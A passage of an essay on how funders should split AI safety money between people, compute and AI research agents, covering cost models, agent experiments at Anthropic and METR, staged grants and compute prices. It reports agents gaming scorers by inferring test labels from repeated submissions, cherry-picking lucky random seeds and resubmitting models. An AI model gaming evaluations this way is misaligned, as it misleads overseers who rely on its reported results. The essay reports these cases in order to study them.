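A gift can influence research even if the giver asks for nothing in return. Dina notes that the British work will use Nvidia's own software for running agents safely, so researchers may improve Nvidia's products. Nvidia profits from AI development in general, but it has less reason than a chatbot's seller to care whether that chatbot passes a test.

API credits from the company under study are more of a problem. The company can decline to renew them after an embarrassing paper, and a researcher who expects this may choose a safer question. Suppose a project to test a company's safety claims requires $250,000 for a researcher and $50,000 for API use, and is worth the $300,000 it costs. The company offers to cover the API use with credits, but accepting them would make the researcher 20% less likely to publish a result unfavorable to the company.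 If almost all the project's value comes from the chance of publishing such a result, accepting the credits loses about 20% of $300,000, or $60,000, which is more than the $50,000 saved.

In that case, a donor should pay the $50,000 in cash. This removes the fear of losing a subsidy, though the researcher still isn't fully independent because the company can see the queries and close the account. For a theorist who wants help with a proof, the same credits are probably harmless.

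A pooled fund reduces each company's influence. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's total, and OpenAI says it has no influence over which projects the fund selects. Other funders have weaker financial ties to AI companies. According to Manifund, the Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving invests in some AI companies but by default donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial stake in the policies it supports.

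## What changes when compute buys research labour?

A research team can use tokens to test a model or to have a model do some of the research. AI agents now write code, run experiments and attempt proofs, so the compute line in a grant budget may pay for equipment, labour or both. Automated research labour is research that AI agents do and a team pays for as compute.

AI companies are using compute to buy more and more research labour. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Because a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started below 1%. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite OpenAI's figure, found no public figures for what any AI company spends on this kind of labour.

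### Counting agents as workers

The simplest way to include agents in a budget is to add them to the headcount. Let H be the number of human researchers, K the yearly spending on agents, and c the cost of running one agent for as many hours as a person works in a year. The team can then afford K/c agents. If one agent does A times as much research as one person, the team's effective labour is

L = H + AK/c

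In one experiment at Anthropic, an agent cost about $22 an hour, including the chips it used, or about $44,000 for a working year of 2,000 hours. A team of four researchers with $176,000 to spend on agents could run four agents for a year. If each agent did half as much research as a person, the team would have the effective labour of six people.

Under this formula, the team should buy whichever kind of labour costs less per unit of research. An agent is a better buy than a person who costs $250,000 a year if it does more than 18% as much research (44,000/250,000). A funder who took the formula literally would stop paying people once agents passed this low threshold.

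The formula breaks down there because agents can't do everything. Tadepalli works out when simple addition is valid. In that model, research consists of many different tasks. People can do all of them, and agents can do a share α. Let X stand for AK/c, the agents' contribution. The total is H + X as long as

α ≥ X / (H + X)

For example, four people with agents that can do the work of another four can match a team of eight only if the agents are capable of at least half the tasks. The people can then concentrate on the other half. If the agents can do only a fifth of the tasks, they have more capacity than that fifth needs, while the people have too little time for the rest, and the team does less research than eight people would.

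The table applies Tadepalli's model to a team of four people. It uses the paper's σ of 0.61, which here describes how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. Each entry is the number of human researchers who would produce the same amount of research.

| Agents' contribution (X) | Agents can do 20% of tasks | 50% of tasks | 80% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.1 | 8 | 8 |
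| 16 | 6.6 | 13.8 | 20 |
| 100 | 6.9 | 19.6 | 70 |
| Unlimited | 7.1 | 24 | 248 |

If agents can do only a fifth of the tasks, no token budget will make the team as productive as eight people. If they can do half, going from 16 to 100 costs more than six times as much and raises output by about 42%. A funder therefore needs to know both what the agents cost and which tasks they can't do.

### How fast the agents are improving

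Nobody has a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the growth of α from time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days. At that rate, agents that could do half of a team's tasks would be able to do 80% of them a little over four months later.

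The estimate seems too optimistic for safety research. It comes from 96 tasks, mostly in software, and assumes that a model can do every task below a certain length. A safety researcher may need only an hour to decide whether an experiment measures honesty, but that doesn't make the decision easy to automate.

Both papers also address whether AI research could keep speeding itself up without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would require each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which is probably an overestimate. Even a fourfold gain works out to only 9% for each of the 16 points that the company's models had gained since February 2025, though the gain per point seems to be rising.

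Tadepalli finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations but warns against treating that figure as the probability that one will happen. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need. It is so uncertain how good agents will be in two years that a funder probably shouldn't fix the split between salaries and tokens for much longer than that.

### Experiments can hold agents back

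An AI agent that proposes an experiment still needs chips to run it on. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat human labour, the compute that runs agents, and the compute that runs experiments as three separate inputs. Adding agents helps less and less if the team can't test the agents' ideas.

If a team doubles its effective labour but not its spending on experiments, the increase in output depends on how easily labour can replace experiments (σ in the CES model). With the Cobb-Douglas formula and a γ of 0.3, output rises by 62% (2^0.7 is 1.62). If experiments and labour only work in fixed proportions, output doesn't rise at all.

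This also changes how a funder should read a compute budget. In the million-dollar example, the best split was $300,000 for compute and $700,000 for people. If the team spends $200,000 of its labour money on agents and keeps two researchers, its compute bill rises to $500,000, half of the budget, but it still spends 30% on experiments and 70% on labour.

The best compute share of 29% to 44% from computer vision is based on models published before 2022, when researchers had no AI agents to do research work. A funder who applies that range today should not count tokens used for research labour as compute.

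### Agents against researchers at Anthropic

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents a problem that stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A small, weak model labels training examples, and the agents must find a way to train a stronger model well despite the errors in those labels. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

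Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 agent-hours in total. They shared findings on a forum and reached 0.97. Anthropic says the tokens and model training cost about $18,000.

At $150 an hour, two people working seven eight-hour days cost $16,800, nearly the same as the agents. The agents got a far better result, but they could submit unlimited answers for scoring, and they exploited this. Some worked out the correct test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Others tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

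The agents' ideas had mixed results outside the original test. Wen and colleagues tested two of them on mathematics and coding problems. One worked on both, while the other failed on coding. They also tried a top-performing idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the half-point improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

The follow-up *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) came closer to everyday safety work. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten faults in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods. Each method got about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the results. The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score without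 a significant loss on three tests of general ability.

Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults the researchers worked on, taking 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at $4 an hour in tokens, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Five agents running for 6.4 hours therefore used about $128 of tokens, while a researcher who took the full eight hours cost $1,200.

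That gap exaggerates the agents' advantage. The $4 excludes the cost of chips, and the people had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents learned from roughly 150 scored attempts. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas 20%, but this compares the agents' best methods with the average human idea. The agents' lead over the best human proposal was 20%. Chen and colleagues don't regard the contest as a direct comparison, and suggest that agents find promising methods and people refine them.

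These fixes generalised better than those in the earlier study, working on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. But Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of automated audit that produced this score, and the audit covered only the ten faults. Nobody tested whether the gains would survive a lot of further training.

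When Chen and colleagues started agents from a researcher's idea in 30 runs, the agents did about as well as in 30 runs without one. But Wen and colleagues saw much faster progress when they gave each agent a different rough direction, because agents without one soon converged on the same few approaches. So people may add little by proposing methods once there is a good test to optimise. Somebody still has to build that test, and Wen and colleagues now consider building it the main bottleneck.

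Another version of the follow-up is titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). This narrower title is fairer, since the results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

### What METR found when it counted every dollar

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, compared agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, which people had already worked on for two years. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100s. They have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

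METR interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that a further 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then let six models work as agents for up to five days and $10,000 each, counting both tokens and chips. METR defines the "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an agent and a person make equal progress. The agent is a better buy than the person only below that budget.

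The two oldest models made no real progress. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300, with Claude Opus 4.8 the highest. Opus 4.8 found a speedup of about 1.5% by the end of its run, while $10,000 of human work would be expected to bring 4%. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup. Many of the other changes were too closely fitted to this one problem.

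METR's result depends heavily on what human progress costs, which is hard to estimate. If people could achieve a 1% speedup for $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall to $120. If it cost them $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400. The Decoder points out that METR didn't test newer models such as Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic says wastes less effort on dead ends.

Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs, while compute made up less than a tenth of the cost of a typical record by the two human contributors. They spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on compute for about 25 records between them, or around $300 per record. A typical record also took them about 24 hours of work, worth $3,600. One of them said the bottleneck was ideas.

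METR attributes some of the agents' spending to its own setup, which gave them constant access to 32 chips. Even so, cheaper tokens alone won't reduce the cost of agents like these by much. If experiments are 80% of the cost and tokens are the rest, halving the price of tokens saves only 10%.

Agents did very well at Anthropic and fairly badly on the speedrun, probably because the people at Anthropic had only hours or days to work on their problems, while about $250,000 of human effort had already gone into the speedrun. Agents seem to find the easy improvements quickly and then run out, so running the same agent twice doesn't double the gain. This suggests that a team should spend a few thousand dollars on agents for each of many new problems with clear scores, rather than $10,000 on one that experts have already worked on extensively.

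### Resolution's plan

The largest philanthropic bet on automated research labour described here is Coefficient Giving's grant of up to $160 million to Resolution, an alignment organisation. Of that, $52 million depends on Resolution hiring successfully and needing the compute. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and pays well above nonprofit and academic norms, though it can't match the equity that AI companies offer. It will buy tokens and chips for small and medium-sized experiments but won't do large training runs.

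Making the last $52 million depend on both hiring and compute seems sensible, since tokens are worth little without people to direct the agents.

As a rough estimate, suppose Resolution has 60 staff at a full cost of $400,000 each a year and the base has to last two years. Salaries and overhead would take $48 million, leaving $60 million for compute, or $500,000 per person per year. That is about two and a half times the annual rate of the most generous MATS allowance. Resolution would have more per person while it was still hiring.

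The organisation expects most of its impact to come from automation and thinks theory is the best place to try it. An agent working on experiments may improve a score without learning anything. In theoretical work, the team can ask for a proof as well as a test, so it has two ways to catch a bad idea. Resolution claims that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" and that even an incomplete proof is worth hundreds.

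Theoretical work also avoids some of the cost that METR measured, since an agent trying to prove something mostly needs tokens. Agents are now good enough to be worth trying. As evidence, Resolution cites the rapid improvement of coding agents since late 2025 and an AI result that settled a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

A correct proof can still be about the wrong thing. Resolution admits that its theorems will describe simplified versions of real AI systems, so even a computer-checked proof will need experimental support. It also says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that models don't yet have the judgement of the best human researchers, so it plans to organise the work around people with good research taste. It isn't confident that automation will succeed in time.

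### Why errors may be hard to catch

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes the most developed case for doubt. Two of its four authors, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, are now on Resolution's founding team, so the organisation knows the argument well.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can verify success, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. Writing the code for an experiment is crisp, but deciding what the result implies about a future model is fuzzy, and people often get it wrong without noticing. Alignment research has many fuzzy tasks because nobody can safely deploy a dangerous model to see whether it behaves, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence and judge how much it means.

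Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to find than people's. Developers train agents partly on human approval, so the errors that survive tend to be the ones that people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. Agents also produce so much work that reviewers may start to rush.

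A reader can be misled by combining papers that are each correct. Suppose a company starts with even odds that its next model is secretly pursuing goals of its own, and ten papers by AI agents each halve those odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But agents that share training may all rely on the same assumption. If the other nine papers add nothing to the first, the chance is still 33%.

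Later experiments expose such errors in many sciences, but in alignment, an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone notices the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how many more undetected errors agents make than people, and such errors would be hard to count. The Anthropic experiments don't resolve this worry, because their agents worked on problems with a score, but they give it some support. Wen and colleagues failed to foresee how their agents would cheat even on a well-defined problem. Chen and colleagues monitored their agents more closely and caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to get a lucky score.

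The argument also limits what Resolution can expect from its two filters, proof and experiment. If a wrong idea has a 20% chance of getting past each filter and the two fail independently, only 4% of wrong ideas get past both. If the proof and the experiment rest on the same mistaken assumption, the figure could be as high as 20%.

### How many agents can one researcher check?

Suppose a senior researcher has 30 hours a week to check agents' work, and each agent produces one result in a 40-hour week. At $22 an hour, each agent costs $880 a week, or $44,000 a year. The time needed to check each result limits how much compute the researcher can use.

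| Hours to check one result | Agents one researcher can check | Compute those agents use per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | $2.6 million |
| 3 | 10 | $440,000 |
| 10 | 3 | $132,000 |
| 30 | 1 | $44,000 |

If checking takes three hours, an eleventh agent costs another $44,000 a year and adds nothing, because nobody has time to check its results. A second senior researcher would let the team use ten more agents. A team that has reached this limit should spend additional money on people, even if compute looks cheap and plentiful.

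Compute can therefore raise the value of senior staff. Let v be the value of a checked result, a the cost of the agent that produced it and t the hours needed to check it. An hour of the researcher's checking time is worth

(v − a) / t

If v is $2,000, a is $880 and t is three hours, the hour is worth $373. If agents cost half as much, it is worth $520. This gives Resolution a reason to pay more than other nonprofits do, if higher pay attracts people who are good at checking.

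The $500,000 per person in the Resolution example would pay for about 11 agents at $22 an hour, leaving the researcher about 2.6 hours to check each result. At $4 an hour, which may be nearer the cost of agents that do only theory, it would pay for more than 60, leaving less than half an hour per result. That may be enough when a computer has verified a proof, but not for deciding whether the theorem is informative about real models.

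Checking faster is a poor way around the limit because it can let through more wrong results. Suppose 20 out of 100 results are right, and a careful reviewer accepts all 20, plus 10% of the 80 wrong ones. Then 8 of the 28 accepted results are wrong, or 29%. If a hurried reviewer also accepts all 20 but lets through 20% of the wrong ones, 16 of the 36 accepted results are wrong, or 44%.

Chen and colleagues had each agent write a short paper about its method before seeing any results, and a monitoring model compared the paper with the code. This makes the work easier to read and harder to rationalise afterwards. Resolution plans to have models check their work against models from another family. This should reduce the shared blind spots that worry Bowkis and colleagues, though models with similar training data may still make some of the same mistakes.

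Junior researchers compete with agents for the same senior attention. Resolution doesn't currently plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring, and acknowledges that this could reduce opportunities for them. An agent at $44,000 a year may well be a better buy than a beginner if a funder looks only at this year's results. But a beginner who gets two years of good supervision may be able to check the work of ten agents, and a funder should count that when comparing the two.

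## How should a funder check and time compute spending?

Funders, like senior researchers, have limited time for checking, and one grant can pay for hundreds of experiments. The sceptic in *At what level of compute spending will AI Safety research be cut off* suspects that individual experiments get far less scrutiny than new hires.

Experiments probably should get less thought than hires, because each one commits less money. Suppose an employer spends 100 hours choosing a researcher who costs $250,000 a year and stays for three years, which is an hour for every $7,500. At the same rate, a $5,000 experiment would get 40 minutes of thought and a $50,000 one nearly seven hours. Most researchers presumably think about a $5,000 experiment for longer than 40 minutes, even if nobody outside the team sees this.

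Small compute bills can add up. A team that runs one $5,000 experiment a week spends $260,000 a year, even though no single experiment is large enough to cause alarm. So a funder needs some control over total compute spending as well as over the largest runs.

### Five ways to control the spending

The time costs in this table are rough judgements.

| Control | Researcher's time | Grantmaker's time | Main weakness |
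|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance per researcher | Almost none | One decision about the limit | Careless runs within the limit |
| Approval above a threshold | Hours per request, plus the wait | Hours per request | Delay |
| Pilot before a full run | Days or weeks | A short second review | Some effects appear only in large runs |
| Shared cluster | Applications, updates and queues | Staff to run it and review projects | Everyone wants it at once |
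| Return of unspent money | Some bookkeeping | Some bookkeeping | A reason to spend it all |

An allowance, such as the monthly limit at MATS, lets a researcher follow up a surprising result the same afternoon. It also caps how much a careless researcher can waste. Advice can catch some mistakes without slowing anyone down. For example, *The Alignment Project*, from the UK AI Security Institute, offers grantees an experienced alignment researcher to discuss ideas with.

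Public computing programmes often ask for more paperwork as requests grow. ACCESS, an American programme that gives researchers time on supercomputers, has four levels. According to its *Project Types*, applicants submit only an overview for the lowest level, one page for the second, up to three pages for the third and up to ten for the highest. Researchers can apply for the first three levels at any time, but for the highest only every six months. They can also start small and move up once they know what they need, according to *Prepare Requests*, also from ACCESS.

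UKRI, Britain's national research funder, has a similar arrangement. It offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours, worth about $27,000 at $2.74 an hour, after a light review by one staff member (*Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*). Successful applicants should get access about a month after applying and have three months to use the hours.

The British government's *AI open access call* (2026) required applicants requesting 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours to review up to five other proposals each, and automatically rejected anyone who missed the review deadline. This saves grantmakers' time mostly by using researchers' time instead. If a review takes three hours, five reviews take about $1,900 worth of a $250,000-a-year researcher's time. That is small compared with a request worth at least $137,000, but unsuccessful applicants spend that time too.

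A funder short of reviewers can also restrict who applies. The *FAR.AI Grant Program*, run by a safety research organisation, considers only researchers nominated by established experts, citing "limited evaluation capacity". This is quick, but it shuts out good researchers the experts don't know.

The Center for AI Safety reviews projects instead of individual runs on its shared cluster. Under its *CAIS Compute Cluster Policies*, researchers with full access have no cap on GPU-hours. They report on their progress three times a year, just after the big conference deadlines, and must keep to safety work that doesn't improve general capabilities. *What research commons can learn from UBI* argues that shared resources save time for both researchers and grant committees. They do, but somebody has to maintain the machines. Capacity can also be hard to determine. The center advertises 256 GPUs on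 its public page, but its *CAIS Compute Cluster* documentation lists 80.

Rules about leftover money affect how people behave near the end of a project. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, reimburses participants for approved spending, so money they don't spend stays with BlueDot. Reimbursement works for a few hundred dollars, but few researchers could pay $50,000 upfront and wait to be repaid. UKRI lets a project request 50% more GPU-hours once it has used over 90% of its allocation, so a researcher who has used 85% has a reason to run unnecessary jobs to pass the threshold. Funders would do better to let teams carry savings over to their next project.

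### When a pilot should come first

A pilot is worth paying for only if its result could change what the team does next. In an invented example, a full run costs $50,000, and its result is worth $150,000 to the funder if the idea behind it is right and nothing if it is wrong. A $2,000 pilot looks promising for 90% of right ideas and 20% of wrong ones.

Suppose the idea has a 40% chance of being right. Running the full experiment immediately is worth 0.4 × $150,000 − $50,000, or $10,000 on average. With a pilot first, the team goes ahead 48% of the time (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2), and the idea is right and gets its full run 36% of the time. The average value is

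0.36 × $150,000 − 0.48 × $50,000 − $2,000 = $28,000

The pilot is worth a net $18,000. It saves $26,000 by cancelling 52% of the full runs, but it costs $2,000 and loses $6,000 by occasionally rejecting a correct idea.

| Chance the idea is right | Full run immediately | Pilot first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$35,000 | −$2,000 | Neither |
| 40% | $10,000 | $28,000 | Pilot |
| 70% | $55,000 | $58,000 | Pilot, just |
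| 90% | $85,000 | $83,000 | Full run |

The full run is worth its cost if the idea has more than a 33% chance of being right. If that chance is 90% before the pilot, a discouraging result would still leave it at about 53%. The team would go ahead whatever the pilot showed, so the $2,000 spent on it would be wasted. If the chance starts at 10%, even a promising pilot would raise it only to 33%.

The example leaves out the researcher's time. If the pilot takes a week, it costs another $5,000 in pay and overhead. The gain at 40% falls to $13,000, and at 70% the team should skip the pilot. A pilot is also useless if wrong ideas pass it as often as right ones, which can happen when an effect appears only in large models.

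A pilot can also improve the budget. NAIRR's *Generalized Resource Estimation*, a guide to an American programme of free computing for AI research, recommends measuring how fast the pilot runs and dividing the total work by that speed. If one GPU processes 1,000 examples an hour, 18 million examples need 18,000 GPU-hours, or about $49,000. The guide suggests testing at two sizes where possible. If two GPUs together process only 1,800 examples an hour, the estimate for running on pairs rises to 20,000 GPU-hours and $55,000.

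Several funders build pilots into their rules. BlueDot expects to pay $50 to $100 for first experiments and up to $500 once there are promising results, with a separate application for each stage. The form usually takes under 15 minutes, and BlueDot typically answers within five working days. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026) advises researchers to use a start-up project to prove that their code works on many chips before they request a large allocation. NAIRR reviews start-up projects in about two weeks. The British open access call scored applicants partly on earlier GPU use and on whether their research needed more.

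### When review costs more than it saves

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a funder reviews every large run. The researcher spends four hours on each request, at $125 an hour, and the grantmaker spends two, at $300 an hour, so each review costs $1,100. If the funder stops one run in ten, and is always right to do so, the reviews pay for themselves only on runs that cost more than $11,000.

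Waiting can cost more than the paperwork. If the researcher gets half as much done during a week's wait, the delay costs another $2,500 and raises the threshold to $36,000. Reviewing a $5,000 run under these rules would save $500 on average and cost $3,600. The threshold is higher still if reviewers sometimes reject good experiments, or if a grantmaker's hour is worth more than $300, which seems likely given how few grantmakers there are.

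Checking afterwards makes more sense for smaller runs. A funder could choose five of last year's 50 experiments at random and ask what the team learned from each. Researchers don't have to wait for approval, and they have a reason to think about every run because they may have to explain any of them.

Before starting, the researcher can also write a few sentences on what would happen if the project succeeded and what they would learn if it failed. Schmidt Sciences lists leaving these out among the common reasons proposals fail. Writing them takes perhaps ten minutes, much less work than a review, and gives the sceptic the theory of change they asked for.

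### Hobbhahn's staged grants

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, wants funders to pay out much larger grants in stages. In *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, he proposes grants for teams that have AI agents do safety research through a pipeline, a repeatable process that can use more and more compute. His example has three payments.

| Step | Team and overhead | Compute and scaling | Total | What releases the next step |
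|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 million | $3 million | $5 million | Evidence that funder and team agreed on in advance |
| 2 | $4 million | $10 million | $14 million | For instance, four more data points with little or no fall in returns |
| 3 | $8 million | $100 million | $108 million | Continued gains could justify going to $1 billion |

The first grant lasts a year. By default, the evidence is a graph of some measure of safety against money spent. If the line keeps rising, and the funder and the team still believe that the measure tracks safety, the funder quickly pays for the next step. The third step could follow the second within a few months. After that, the team has to publish enough for others to use the work. The team might also help AI companies adopt the method, join one of those companies or start a business.

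Hobbhahn wants funders to announce such grants openly. He argues that funders have been so cautious that few applicants would think to ask for this much, and that the people best able to run such a project could start an ordinary company instead. He thinks Apollo's work on methods for monitoring AI would suit such a grant, so he has a stake in the proposal. But he would open the grants to any capable team, including companies that accept restrictions and publish their results.

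The stages greatly reduce what a funder should expect to pay. If 30% of projects pass the first step and half of those pass the second, the average cost per project is

$5 million + 0.3 × $14 million + 0.15 × $108 million = $25.4 million

A funder who promised all three payments to every project would pay $127 million per project. The percentages are invented, but the last payment is most of the total, so the saving is large unless nearly every project passes.

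### When the measure improves and safety doesn't

The obvious danger is that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it (Goodhart's law). Suppose a team runs a pipeline to find serious faults in AI models. After the first $3 million of compute, it has reported 100 faults, and experts agree that 80 are real. After another $10 million, it has reported a total of 400, of which 90 are real. The number of reported faults has quadrupled, but the team has found only 10 more real ones.

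Hobbhahn accepts that this may happen. He suggests looking for more robust measures, and says that if every measure in a programme turns out to be misleading, the funder has learned something useful and should probably stop.

This reply works only if somebody notices. In the example, an expert could check 50 of the 400 reported faults and find about 11 real ones, compared with about 40 in a similar sample from the first step. At an hour per fault and $150 an hour, the check costs $7,500, trivial next to a $108 million decision. The team shouldn't choose the sample or know in advance which other tests the funder will use.

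Even real faults may have little to do with existential risk. Chen and colleagues, whose agents improved several safety scores, write that it is hard to measure whether automated alignment research speeds progress towards aligned AI. One commenter on Hobbhahn's proposal argues that because $100 million is a sizeable fraction of all the money for reducing existential risk from AI, a pipeline that does well on its measure should solve a sizeable fraction of the problem. This seems the right standard for the third step, which would take about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to grant for AI in 2026. It is too strict for the first step, which is meant to find out whether a pipeline could meet it.

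Another commenter worries that separate teams would each push up their own measure instead of working together. Making teams publish after the first step would help, because rivals could then test the measure before the funder commits $108 million to it.

A third objection is that these grants would take grantmakers' time away from other projects. That is true of the first step, where a funder might review many proposals to find a few good ones. But the later steps should need unusually little time per dollar, because the funder already knows the team and has agreed on the test.

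### Compute is easier to stop than a salary

Funding in stages suits compute because a team can rent more chips within days, if they are available, and stop paying when it turns them off. Finding a good researcher may take months, and the new hire reasonably expects the job to last. Coefficient Giving also made part of Resolution's grant conditional, but a team can't easily hire someone on the condition that results keep improving.

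In *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a joint call by the Cooperative AI Foundation and several other funders, Schmidt Sciences says it pays for large multi-year projects one year at a time, depending on their progress. It can make an exception when a university must secure several years of money before hiring a postdoctoral researcher. In that case, if the project fails after a year, the funder can still cancel the next year's compute spending, but it has already paid the postdoc's salary for that year.

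Compute spending is less flexible when a team signs a one-year chip contract, and on-demand chips can sell out. Researchers are also easier to reassign than compute, since they can move to a better project if theirs fails. So a funder who is unsure about a project should prefer compute it can stop paying for, but one who is unsure only about which project is best may prefer to hire a good researcher.

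### Should a funder wait for cheaper compute?

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the inflation-adjusted cost of computing fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006, or about 36% a year. At that rate, a funder who waited a year could buy 57% more compute with the same money.

The funder also has to consider how much research loses by coming later. Let i be the yearly return on savings, π next year's price of compute divided by today's, and δ the value of research done next year compared with the same research now. A dollar saved for a year does

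(1 + i)δ / π

times as much good as a dollar spent on compute today. The table assumes a 4% return. The middle column uses the 20% yearly discount from the Center for AI Safety's model, and the last is for a funder who thinks that research loses half its value in a year because dangerous AI may arrive soon.

| Price of compute after a year | Research loses 20% of its value | Research loses 50% |
|---|---|---|
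| Falls by 36% | 1.30 | 0.81 |
| Stays the same | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Rises by 40% | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Rises tenfold | 0.08 | 0.05 |

Waiting makes sense only in the top middle cell. The price would have to fall by more than 17% in a year with a 20% discount, and by almost half with a 50% discount, but one-year H100 contracts became more expensive last winter.

Whether a team should wait to buy compute also depends on which model it needs. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that a shortage will push up the price of the strongest models, while smaller and cheaper ones quickly catch up with today's best. A team that wants a model to sort transcripts can therefore save money by waiting, but waiting doesn't help a team that must test the strongest model available, because next year's strongest model will be a different one and may cost more.

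### The case for much dearer compute

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* that compute prices could rise sharply over the next few years. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, while AI companies' compute has grown only threefold. For revenue to keep growing faster than compute, companies would have to earn higher margins, use more of their compute to serve customers, or pay more for compute. Patel thinks the first two have limits, so the price of compute should also rise.

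Patel reasons that if a chip equivalent to one H100 could run an AI that did the work of a human software engineer, the chip should rent for over $250,000 a year at current pay. That is about $28.50 an hour, 15 times the spot price Patel uses and about ten times October's price of $2.74. At that rate, a $1 million reserve would buy about 35,000 GPU-hours, compared with 365,000 at October's price.

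The supply of compute may not respond quickly. Patel explains the threefold yearly growth in AI compute by multiplying a factor of 1.4 from better chips, 1.2 from new factories and 1.8 from moving production capacity from other devices to AI chips. The last source will soon run out, since AI is set to take 86% of one leading manufacturing process by the end of 2027. Without it, AI compute would grow about 1.7-fold a year.

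The $250,000 figure is the weakest part of the argument. Millions of artificial engineers might make engineering much cheaper, and the rent on their chips would fall with it. Patel replies that skilled immigration doesn't usually lower wages in the long run, but admits that this shock could be too big and too fast for the comparison to hold. A reader suggests that the figure could drop to $50,000 once agents have taken over coding, which is $5.70 an hour, only about twice today's price. Another reader thinks cheap Chinese open-weight models undermine the argument.

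Demand may also grow more slowly than Patel supposes. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed to about 47% a quarter, a rate that would multiply revenue by about 4.7 over a year, not by ten. Patel acknowledges that predictions of scarcity have a poor record. For example, the biologist Paul Ehrlich lost a bet that a basket of metals would rise in price during the 1980s. Patel wrote the argument in about two hours and expects compute to become cheap again eventually, so a funder should treat the tenfold rise as a serious possibility but not base a budget on it.

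Such a rise would hurt some research more than others. If chips become expensive because each can do an engineer's work, a team that rents one to run an agent at least gets that work in return, while a team that needs chips for a training run pays ten times as much for the same experiment. Teams that plan large training studies therefore have the most to gain from running them early or fixing a price in advance.

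### Short timelines

Hobbhahn thinks powerful AI may arrive soon and wants funders to aim for $1–50 billion a year across the field over the next two to three years. On that view, δ is low and waiting for cheaper chips is a mistake. A funder who expects decades of useful research can wait longer.

Others would save money until AI agents are good enough to do most of the research. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) describes an argument that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months, and disputes its assumption that model capability is the main constraint on alignment research. If the main constraint is instead a lack of good tests and human judgement, a team has to develop them before that period starts.

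Patel's argument is another reason not to save everything for those months. Agents good enough to do most alignment research could probably do a lot of commercial work too, so a safety funder would be trying to rent chips just when other buyers had found a profitable use for them.
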